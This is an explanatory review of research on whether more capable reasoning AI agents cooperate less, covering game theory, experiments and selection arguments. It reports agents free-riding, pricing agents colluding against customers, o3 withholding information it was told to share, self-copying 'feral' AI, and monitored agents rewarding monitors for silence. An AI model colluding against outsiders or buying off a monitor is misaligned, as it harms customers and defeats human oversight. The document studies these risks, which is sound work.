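# Safety stakes of a capability–cooperation tradeoff among reasoning AI agents

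## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The capability–cooperation tradeoff is the hypothesis that AI agents become less cooperative as they become more capable. It drew attention in 2025, when Li and Shirado gave language models a choice between contributing their points to a common project and keeping them (*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*). OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96 times out of 100, while o1, which reasons through a problem before it answers, contributed 20 times. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models cooperated less, in a game where players could join an institution with the power to sanction others.

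These results were worrying because companies were beginning to let language models buy and bargain for people. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to Perplexity's shopping assistant, which makes purchases for its users, and to early marketplaces with AI agents on both sides of a trade. If the models best at hard problems are also the least willing to contribute to a common benefit, customers who pick the most capable agent will fill such markets with free-riders, meaning parties that enjoy a common benefit without contributing to it.

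Affonso cites meta-analyses in which people contributed about 38% of their money in games of this kind. GPT-4o contributed far more than that and o1 somewhat less, so the large drop between the two models starts from an unusually high level.

### Models, agents and principals

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. Some models can run with or without this step, or with more or less of it, which is useful for experiments.

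An agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, making purchases or running code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and feeds the results back. Many experiments on cooperation prompt the model with very little harness around it. A deployed agent also has tools, a memory and a company's instructions, any of which may change how it behaves.

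An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A delegate is an agent that negotiates or decides on a principal's behalf. When two delegates haggle over the price of a used car, only their principals gain or lose money.

### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do. To cooperate is to choose the action that serves the group; to defect is to choose the one that serves oneself at the group's expense. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for cooperation among language models, use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

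| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so a player who cares only about points defects whatever the other does. Two such players earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. The exact numbers do not matter as long as defecting against a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

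A public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and split it equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, everyone finishes with 200 points, and if nobody does, everyone keeps 100. But each 100 points contributed returns only 50 to the contributor, while the other 150 go to the rest of the group. A player who contributes therefore finishes with 50 points fewer than if they had kept their points, whatever the others do. A free-rider among three contributors finishes with 250 points.

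In a common-pool resource, the temptation is to take too much. The resource is a stock that anyone can draw on, that regrows if users draw on it moderately, and that they can exhaust. A fishery is the usual example. When one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it and it can no longer breed, so a fleet that overfishes for a few seasons may have no fish left. In the public goods game, by contrast, players get new points each round however badly the previous round went.

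A one-shot game is played once, so a defector never faces the victim again. In a repeated game, the players meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier conduct. The figures of 96 and 20 come from one-shot games.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The gap in cooperation between GPT-4o and o1 could support any of three claims: that turning on reasoning makes the same model cooperate less, that reasoning models cooperate less than other models, or that more capable models in general cooperate less. Only the third is the capability–cooperation tradeoff. If reasoning itself lowers cooperation, a company can turn it down before sending an agent into a negotiation. If the cause is how developers train reasoning models, the company can do little except buy a different model. If capability itself lowers cooperation, the problem will grow with every new release.

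To show that reasoning itself lowers cooperation, an experimenter has to hold the model fixed and change only the amount of reasoning. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, make this point about their own comparison of older direct-answer models with newer reasoning ones, and would prefer a graded range of settings to a simple on and off. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort in a prisoner's dilemma, and told it how similar the other player was. At the high setting, Gemini defected when similarity was below 50% and cooperated when it was above, as a payoff calculation recommends in that set-up. More reasoning brought Gemini closer to this calculation, which sometimes favoured cooperating.

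A test of this kind also needs cooperation to start high enough that it can fall. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning in one-shot games, and it defected almost every time in both conditions, so their comparison could hardly have detected a drop in cooperation caused by reasoning. Asking a direct-answer model to write out its steps is also not quite the same test. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o and saw cooperation drop sharply, but the last step in their example sequence was to "ensure self-interest".

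Judging the statement about reasoning models as a type requires many pairs of models, from several developers, that differ only in reasoning. Such pairs are hard to find. de Melo and colleagues note that their two groups also differ in training data, size, safety training and the use of human feedback. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by one company share their foundations. This is reasonable but unconfirmed, and GPT-4o and o1 were released seven months apart. The two types may also be growing more alike. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, two recent models without reasoning defected as steadily as the reasoning models did, and only the older GPT-4o still cooperated with any frequency. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. If so, a model that answers without reasoning may still have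 learned from the output of models that reason.

Testing for a general tradeoff requires a measure of capability taken from outside the game and a wide spread of models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) compared eight models' performance on a shared task with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.16, which is close to zero. With only eight models, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate trend in either direction. Affonso tested 25 models and found opposite changes at two companies. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. If the tradeoff were general, cooperation would have fallen at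 both. The OpenAI models in that comparison are also small and cheap, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The striking tradeoff among OpenAI's small models therefore does not extend to Google's models, or even to OpenAI's own larger ones.

### Four things called cooperation

Researchers use "cooperation" for at least four kinds of behavior. Most of the alarming results concern one of them, an agent's willingness to give up some of its own payoff to benefit the group. Researchers measure this with the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

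Yadav, Black and Sourbut designed a task in which agents can help each other without giving anything up. Ten copies of a model hold pieces of information that the others need. The sender keeps a copy of any piece it sends, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. OpenAI's o3 nonetheless reached only 17% of the best possible result, against 50% for the weaker o3-mini. Rational self-interest does not explain o3's low result, because a selfish agent would have no reason to refuse to share.

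*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, treats commitment as a separate part of cooperation because parties often have "incentives to renege" once the other side has done its share. A test of whether a model keeps agreements must let it make a promise and then give it a profitable chance to break that promise. A one-shot game without messages gives the model no way to make a promise, so defecting in it does not count as breaking one.

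In bargaining, a buyer and seller may both prefer some sale to none and still fail to agree on a price. Affonso found that the models most willing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma bargained no less hard than the others. Models demanded between 32% and 51% of the sum being divided, whatever their cooperation rate. These demands measure how hard a model bargains, which is related to but distinct from how often it closes a deal.

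An agent can show one of these kinds of conduct without the others. A delegate that never volunteers a contribution might still honour every contract it signs, which may make it the better partner for a supplier. Another might agree to everything and deliver nothing. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, accordingly lists altruism at a material cost, keeping commitments and searching for mutual gains as separate properties that each need their own test. It comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

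### Disposition and capacity

A model's choices in a bare game show at most its disposition (what it tends to do), not its capacity (what it could do under suitable rules). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* makes the same distinction, using the terms propensity and capability.

Tewolde and colleagues show how far models' cooperation can fall short of their ability to cooperate. They tested six models on four social dilemmas and scored the results from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.07 in the unmodified games. The experimenters then added cooperation mechanisms, which are rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The score rose to 0.80 when players could sign contracts that attached payments to each action, and to 0.70 when they could hand their decision to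 a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. The same models had almost always defected without these mechanisms, so they plainly did not lack the ability to cooperate.

How to interpret such scores depends on the instructions the models were given. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected in a one-shot game was following its instructions. Li and Shirado set no goal, and their prompt described preferable strategies as uncertain. Their result is better evidence of how a model behaves without an assigned goal.

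Tilli warns that cooperation may also reassure people falsely when it comes from not understanding the game. de Melo and colleagues checked for this with a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. The older, direct-answer models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer reasoning models always did. Some of the older models' apparent goodwill or selfishness may therefore have been a habit of matching the other player regardless of the payoffs. Yadav and colleagues distinguished a lack of ability from a lack of cooperation by automating half of the exchange. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%, which suggests that o3 could do the task but did not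 share information.

### Who gains and who may be harmed

More cooperation can leave a principal worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with everyone earns nothing from each exploiter it meets, and its principal bears the loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism and looks for agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present. For principals as a group, the worry is too little cooperation. In Li and Shirado's repeated games, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its group, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total. A customer comparing two agents in the same group would see o1's higher earnings but not the lower group total.

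Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, such as customers or overseers. When two sellers' agents agree on a high price and stick to it, they cooperate with each other, but buyers pay more. An agent that defects on its partners does harm in a shared fishery, but in a price-fixing ring its defection may protect customers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also warns that agents can use cooperative skill to shut others out, and that some of the abilities involved are close to coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that understanding other agents helps with deception and manipulation as well as with working together.

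## What theory predicts if stronger agents cooperate less

If stronger agents did cooperate less, the damage would depend on what they were doing together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three types. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together on it. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. Examples include overfishing a lake, lawsuits and wars. The third type is collusion, such as price-fixing.

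To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. A low-stakes example of conflict is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which gives the user a little flexibility but leaves the restaurants full for everyone else.

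Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals differ from what people want, and a more capable agent pursues its goals more effectively. The capability–cooperation tradeoff is mainly a hypothesis about conflict. o3's failure to pass on information in the task of Yadav and colleagues does not fit this division neatly. It was miscoordination, since all ten agents had the same goal, yet the stronger model did worse than the weaker one.

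### How much a defection costs

Two games used by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, show how differently the same fall in cooperation can turn out. One is the public goods game. With n players, one unit each to contribute or keep, and a multiplier of k, a player's payoff is

(contributors × k / n), plus 1 for a free-rider.

With n = 4, k = 2 and 100 points as the unit, this is Li and Shirado's game. The payoffs sum to n + contributors × (k − 1), which here is 4 plus the number of contributors. Each defection therefore lowers the group's total by 1 unit, however many players have already defected.

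The other is a threshold game, which resembles neighbours paying for a flood wall. If at least m players contribute, everyone receives k, including those who paid nothing. If fewer contribute, the wall does not get built and the contributors have wasted their money. Non-contributors keep their 1 unit either way. With four players, a threshold of two and k = 2, the totals compare as follows:

| Contributors | Group total, public goods game | Group total, threshold game |
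|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the threshold game, the group does best with exactly two contributors. A third and a fourth each give up a unit without adding any benefit, so a group of very cooperative agents ends up with 8 units instead of 10. But with only one contributor, the total falls to 3. This drop grows with the group. Among 64 players with a threshold of 32, losing one decisive contributor lowers the group's total by 127 units, compared with 1 unit in a public goods game of the same size with k still at 2.

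The incentive to defect also differs. In the public goods game, an agent earns half a unit more by free-riding, whatever the others do. In the threshold game, an agent whose contribution is needed to reach the threshold earns 2 by contributing and only 1 by holding back, so even a purely selfish agent should contribute if it expects exactly one other to do so. But when two agents contribute, they earn 2 each while the two free-riders earn 3 each, so every agent would rather be one of the free-riders. If none of the four contributes, no agent can do better by contributing alone, because a lone contributor earns nothing.

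Experiments usually report how often a model cooperates, but these games show that this rate alone is a poor measure of harm. Suppose each of four agents contributes independently with the same probability. If that probability falls from 90% to 50%, the expected total drops by 1.6 units in the public goods game and by 0.9 in the threshold game. If it then falls to 20%, the total drops by another 1.2 units in the public goods game and 2.9 in the threshold game. In a fishery, the damage also carries over into later seasons.

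### Why selfish agents might spread

In any group playing the public goods game, a free-rider earns 1 unit more than a contributor, so users who compare their agents' earnings within a group will copy the free-rider. Each user who switches to free-riding gains half a unit. But once everyone has switched, each earns 1 unit instead of the 2 they would earn if all contributed, and no user can do better by switching back alone.

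Contributors can do as well as free-riders if they mostly meet other contributors. In groups of four, the share of contributors among their companions has to be more than 33 percentage points higher than among free-riders' companions. In groups of 64, the gap has to be about 49 points. Agents that meet at random have no such gap on average, so free-riding should spread most easily in large anonymous systems. Willis and colleagues found the same in simulations of users who copy more successful peers.

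*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) turns this into a general argument about AI. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since companies run different models, build new models from old ones and imitate whatever sells. Competition then favors agents with fewer scruples. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so Hendrycks expects it to be less successful on average. He calls behavior selfish if it spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.

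Hendrycks also considers several explanations from biology of how cooperation survives. Animals help those who may return the favour, they help their relatives, and groups of cooperators sometimes outcompete other groups. He replies that AI agents will have reason to return favours only as long as people have something to offer them, and that kinship and group loyalty would tie AI agents to one another and not to us. He may well be right, but this reply is about how AI agents would treat people. Hendrycks thinks cooperation could well emerge among the agents themselves, so his argument gives at least as much reason to fear that they will collude as that they will free-ride on each other.

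*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) demonstrates this kind of selection in a small experiment. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In a comparison condition, they chose which agent's prompt to copy and alter at random. Under selection for profit, the agents developed undesirable traits that the experiment did not directly reward. The result shows that selection can work through prompts, without retraining. Because the researchers deliberately built Lewontin's conditions into the market, the experiment cannot show how strong the selection pressure is in real markets.

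The main objection is that people select which AI systems to keep. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones. Developers likewise choose among systems, foresee some of the effects of a change, and borrow improvements from unrelated products. Under such direction, even fierce competition need not produce aggressive agents. Boudry and Friederich do accept that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, would be a grave danger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users.

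These are good reasons to doubt that market competition will turn agents against their own users, but much weaker reasons to expect that it will spare everyone else. A customer who picks the agent that gets the best deals is selecting with full foresight, and may still pick one that books every restaurant in town. An agent can obey its principal perfectly and still free-ride on the principal's behalf. A narrower version of the selection argument therefore remains, in which buyers choose agents by what the agents earn for them, without considering the harm to strangers.

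Selection can also favour helpful systems, but only if the helpers themselves are rewarded. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that can spend some of their resources on helping people. If the benefits return to all systems alike, for example because a thriving human population can support more of them, helpers use up resources that their rivals keep, and selection works against them. If people instead restore the helpful systems first after a shared breakdown, helpers can gain more than they give up. That advantage disappears when people cannot tell well enough which systems helped, or when systems learn to restore themselves. Identifying the helpers also takes effort, and people who make no effort still share the benefits, so this checking is itself a public good on which people can free-ride.

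### Rules under which selfish agents cooperate

An agent that defects because it calculates well should cooperate once the calculation favours it, which is the best reason not to expect the worst. Cooperation mechanisms change the calculation, and Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about four of them: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

The theorem applies to any game in which some outcome would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium does. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the equilibrium and mutual cooperation is the better outcome. Under the theorem, adding any one of the four mechanisms creates a new equilibrium in which the players receive the payoffs of the better outcome. Each player's best choice at every stage is to follow their equilibrium strategy, even after someone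 has deviated, so the threats that sustain the new equilibrium are credible.

Repetition can sustain cooperation if the same players are likely enough to meet again. In the proof, everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects for good. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section, a cooperator earns 2 points a round, while a defector earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. If the chance of another round is 50%, both strategies earn 4 points on average. If it is 80%, cooperating earns 10 on average and defecting earns 7.

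With reputation, players change partners every round but can look up each other's records. For cooperation to last, they too must be likely enough to play again. The records must also show how earlier partners behaved, because otherwise a player who punished a defector looks just like a defector. The proof assumes a complete history, which would be hard to keep in a real marketplace.

A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating for both players if both delegate their choice to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by refusing.

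Under a contract, the players of the prisoner's dilemma might agree that a lone defector pays the other player 2 points. If one cooperates and the other defects, the original payoffs of 0 and 3 become 2 and 1. If both make the same choice, nobody pays. The row player's points again come first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

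Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would have the same effect. When both players follow their interests, neither defects and no payment is made. Selection also reverses, because users who copy the higher-scoring agents now copy cooperators. Tewolde and colleagues report such a reversal in simulated populations under several of the mechanisms.

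A promise without enforcement does not have this effect, since a player who breaks it still collects 3 points. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that letting each player commit to payments independently does not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either, so later work has looked at contracts that bind only after the players accept them. Someone must also be able to see who defected and collect the payment. A restaurant that takes deposits can do both, so an assistant that books every table in town costs its user money. Users of a free public website have no such arrangement with one another. Hammond and colleagues add that the law on the contractual obligations of AI agents is still underdeveloped.

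The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the bad one remains. If every player expects the others to reject all contracts and defect, doing the same is still a best reply, and the equivalent holds for the other three mechanisms. Experiments are needed to test whether language models find the good equilibrium.

There is also a disputed argument that some selfish agents should cooperate without added rules. Many agents will run on the same model, and each might reason that its counterpart will probably choose as it does. With the payoffs above, cooperating has the higher expected score if the chance of matching choices is above 75%. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality, and to evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. The standard objection is that one player's choice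 does not cause the other's, so defecting still earns a point more. If the argument is sound, copies of one model trading in a market could cooperate more than one-shot games against strangers suggest.

### When defection protects outsiders

The analysis so far has counted only the players' payoffs. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are petrol stations, and cooperating means keeping prices high. When both cooperate, their combined profit rises from 2 to 4. Drivers pay the extra 2, and those who now buy less petrol also lose the benefit of what they would have bought, so drivers lose more than the stations gain. A station that defects by undercutting its rival benefits its customers.

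The theorem applies to this pair of stations as it does to any other players. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Courts in most countries would refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but repeated interaction can sustain collusion without one, and neighbouring stations compete every day. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The software was much simpler than a language model, so collusion of this kind does not require advanced reasoning.

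An agent's refusal to cooperate in a one-shot game therefore does little to protect customers from collusion. If the agent defects because it calculates that defecting is in its interest, it will free-ride in a large anonymous group, where nobody can retaliate, but may still collude with a single rival it meets daily to keep prices high. Greater capability could then reduce the cooperation the public wants and increase collusion.

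The same concern applies to safety measures that use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues point out that many such schemes rely on the systems not cooperating with each other. A monitor that will not sacrifice anything to help other agents is an advantage, provided that the agent it watches cannot reward it for staying silent.

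## Experiments with short games and shared tasks

Experiments can test whether language models behave as these calculations recommend. The cheapest experiments to run put a game into a prompt, ask a model for its choice and repeat the question many times. The two 2025 studies that raised the alarm about reasoning models used this method. Developers have since released successors to every model in those studies, so the reported cooperation rates don't describe the latest models, but later experiments have kept much of the design.

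### Adding reasoning to a single choice

Li and Shirado tested ten models on six games, with 100 trials of each. Three were the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, and a dictator game, in which the model has 100 points and may give any number to a partner who has none. The other three measured punishment, which here means giving up points to make a selfish player lose more.

The models formed five pairs, each with one model that answered directly and one that reasoned first. The table shows how many times out of 100 they cooperated, without and then with reasoning:

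| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off and on | 100, 0 | 64, 0 |

Cooperation fell in all ten comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude with reasoning still cooperated at least 93 times out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. A model's developer was therefore about as informative as whether the model reasoned. Affonso found something similar in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperation rates of 25 models ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% and the developer was the best predictor.

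The Claude and Qwen rows are the most useful for judging whether reasoning causes the drop in cooperation, because they compare each model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on lowered Claude's cooperation by 4 and 6 points and eliminated Qwen's. But it also introduces any habits the developer trained into the reasoning mode, which may be why the two models reacted so differently.

Li and Shirado call the pattern "calculated greed", a phrase from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time. Later studies of people gave mixed results. The dictator game results fit this description poorly. A greedy player would give nothing, yet o1 gave 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16 trials. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 points, although it never cooperated in the other two games. In those games a contribution was all or nothing and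 its return depended on what strangers did, so the reasoning models may have been avoiding risk as much as pursuing gain.

Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. In one game, the model gave away some of its points, its partner kept its own, and the model could then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. The reasoning model punished less often in all five pairs. In another game, the model watched one stranger take points from another and could penalise the taker on the same terms. With reasoning, OpenAI's punishment rate fell from 98% to 59%, but DeepSeek's and Claude's rose slightly, to 100%.

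The experimenters tested the effect of instructing GPT-4o to reason by asking it to list a fixed number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen, so most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps. In another version, they showed GPT-4o its own answer and asked it to reflect and respond again, which lowered contributions by 58%. This second result is weak evidence because GPT-4o had nearly always contributed at first, so a tendency to change its answer when questioned would also have lowered the rate.

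In the repeated version of the game, four players met for ten rounds and each received a fresh 100 points every round. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures must be gains on top of the points handed out, because a group that never contributed anything would still hold 4,000 points after ten rounds. With those points included, the totals are about 7,930 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups' fivefold lead in gains is a 67% lead in total points. In groups with two players of each kind, contributions started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less as it played with o1, while o1 contributed slightly more.

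### Groups that can punish free-riders

People often keep contributions up by penalising free-riders, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether language models would do the same. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then pay one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully, and 40 if no one contributed.

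Llama-3.3-70B, a direct-answer model from Meta, contributed 94% of its tokens, about as much as people contributed in the experiment that the researchers copied. The other three direct-answer models contributed between 69% and 74%. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 27%, o1-preview 46%, and o3-mini between 46% and 63%. Llama almost always joined the group with sanctions, while o1-mini did so in 28% of cases. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, but people had done the opposite.

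The range for o3-mini comes from three settings of reasoning effort. Contributions rose with effort, from 46% at the low setting to 55% at medium and 63% at high. This is the study's only comparison that varies reasoning within one model, and its result contradicts the paper's title. However, the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting, and contributions in that run fluctuated widely.

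The o3-mini agents contributed more at the high setting than at the low one, but their average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than they would have earned by contributing nothing. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so the losses must have come from punishments, each of which destroys four tokens. Evidently, reluctance to cooperate is not the only possible problem, since a model can also be too eager to enforce cooperation.

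Llama's generosity may have been a fixed habit. It contributed 94% when the multiplier was 1.2 and still contributed 94% when the researchers raised it to 2.5, which makes contributing far more valuable to the group. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested the same model without reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. It cooperated at least 99.5% of the time, regardless of how many past rounds it could see. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama played only against copies of itself, so no free-rider took advantage of this habit.

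The study's direct-answer models also did some reasoning. Every agent was asked to justify its decision in writing, and the prompt for choosing a group included the instruction to "reason deeply". The experiment therefore compares models trained to reason at length with models that wrote a few sentences. It provides evidence about reasoning models as a type, but little about how reasoning affects any one model.

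### Newer models and the effect of rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash, all from late 2025, and ran Gemini both with and without reasoning. They also tested the older GPT-4o and a version of Qwen3-30B that has no reasoning mode. Every model except Gemini without reasoning had to write out its thinking first.

The four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price between $2 and $5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. Each seller wants to slightly undercut the other, which drives both prices down to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

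When the players met once and no special rules applied, all the recent models defected in all four dilemmas, in most cases every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game, which is surprisingly low compared with the 96% that Li and Shirado recorded for the same model. Contributors got back half of what they put in in both public goods games, so cooperating required the same personal sacrifice. The most likely explanation is a difference in the prompts. Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points and asked for written reasoning, while Li and Shirado did neither in their basic test.

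The researchers then added cooperation mechanisms, with these results on the scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates):

| Rule added to the game | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
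| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under the theorem in the previous section, these rules are equally able to sustain cooperation, but the models used some of them much better than others. With an 80% chance of another round, models scored 0.59 when they kept the same partner and 0.32 when partners changed. Models defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round, as a working reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

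Results were worse with longer records, although the theorem's proof relies on them. The gap between 0.32 and 0.23 may be noise, since scores varied widely among the four games, but the models showed no sign of benefiting from the extra information. This is worrying for open marketplaces, where strangers meet through ratings and seldom deal with each other twice.

Cooperation may not last to the end of a game, even with a fixed partner. De Melo and colleagues had newer reasoning models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some models cooperated through the last round, while others systematically defected in it. The experiment by Tewolde and colleagues could not have revealed this difference because its players never knew which round would be the last.

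Mediators and contracts worked better partly because a single competent agent could set them up for everyone. Each agent drafted a proposal, the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied if they accepted it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding for every player, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to hand their decision to the mediator even when it was in their interest.

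GPT-4o cooperated the most without rules, but it earned the lowest average score under repetition, mediators and contracts. The newer models showed the reverse pattern. In a market with working contracts, the weakest agents may therefore be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the strongest. A separate analysis of the models' written reasoning supports this reading. The models mostly justified cooperation by citing their own payoff and seldom mentioned the welfare of others.

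Contracts did not always divide the gains fairly, so an agent could secure a deal that was still poor for its principal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

The last column of the table comes from a calculation in which users keep switching to better-performing models. The six models started with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps each share grew or shrank with the model's score. Without rules, GPT-4o died out and cooperation nearly vanished. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that made poor use of the rules lost share, and the remaining population cooperated almost perfectly. The calculation only reweighted matches that had already taken place, and no model learned during it. It therefore shows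 which of these six would survive, but a population with a more skilful exploiter might reach a different outcome.

### A shared task in which helping is free

In all these games, helping others lowers a player's own score unless a rule makes up for it. Yadav and colleagues removed this conflict. They had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. The company had 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets, and each agent started with ten of them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. An agent earned $10,000 for each finished task it submitted and then received a new one.

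A public directory listed who held each piece. On its turn, an agent could send and answer any number of requests, and submit any task for which it had all four pieces. These actions cost nothing, and the agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as you have the pieces. An agent that does this receives its missing pieces in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy finished 204, which the researchers took as the optimum.

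Automating half of the exchange, as the researchers did to diagnose o3, can show whether a model that falls short of 204 is unwilling to share or bad at the task. When software answers every request, nobody can withhold anything, and any remaining shortfall must come from poor requests or late submissions. When software makes all the requests, no agent can fail by forgetting to ask, and the researchers attributed any remaining shortfall to agents that did not share. The table gives the results as percentages of the optimum:

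| Model | Normal task | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
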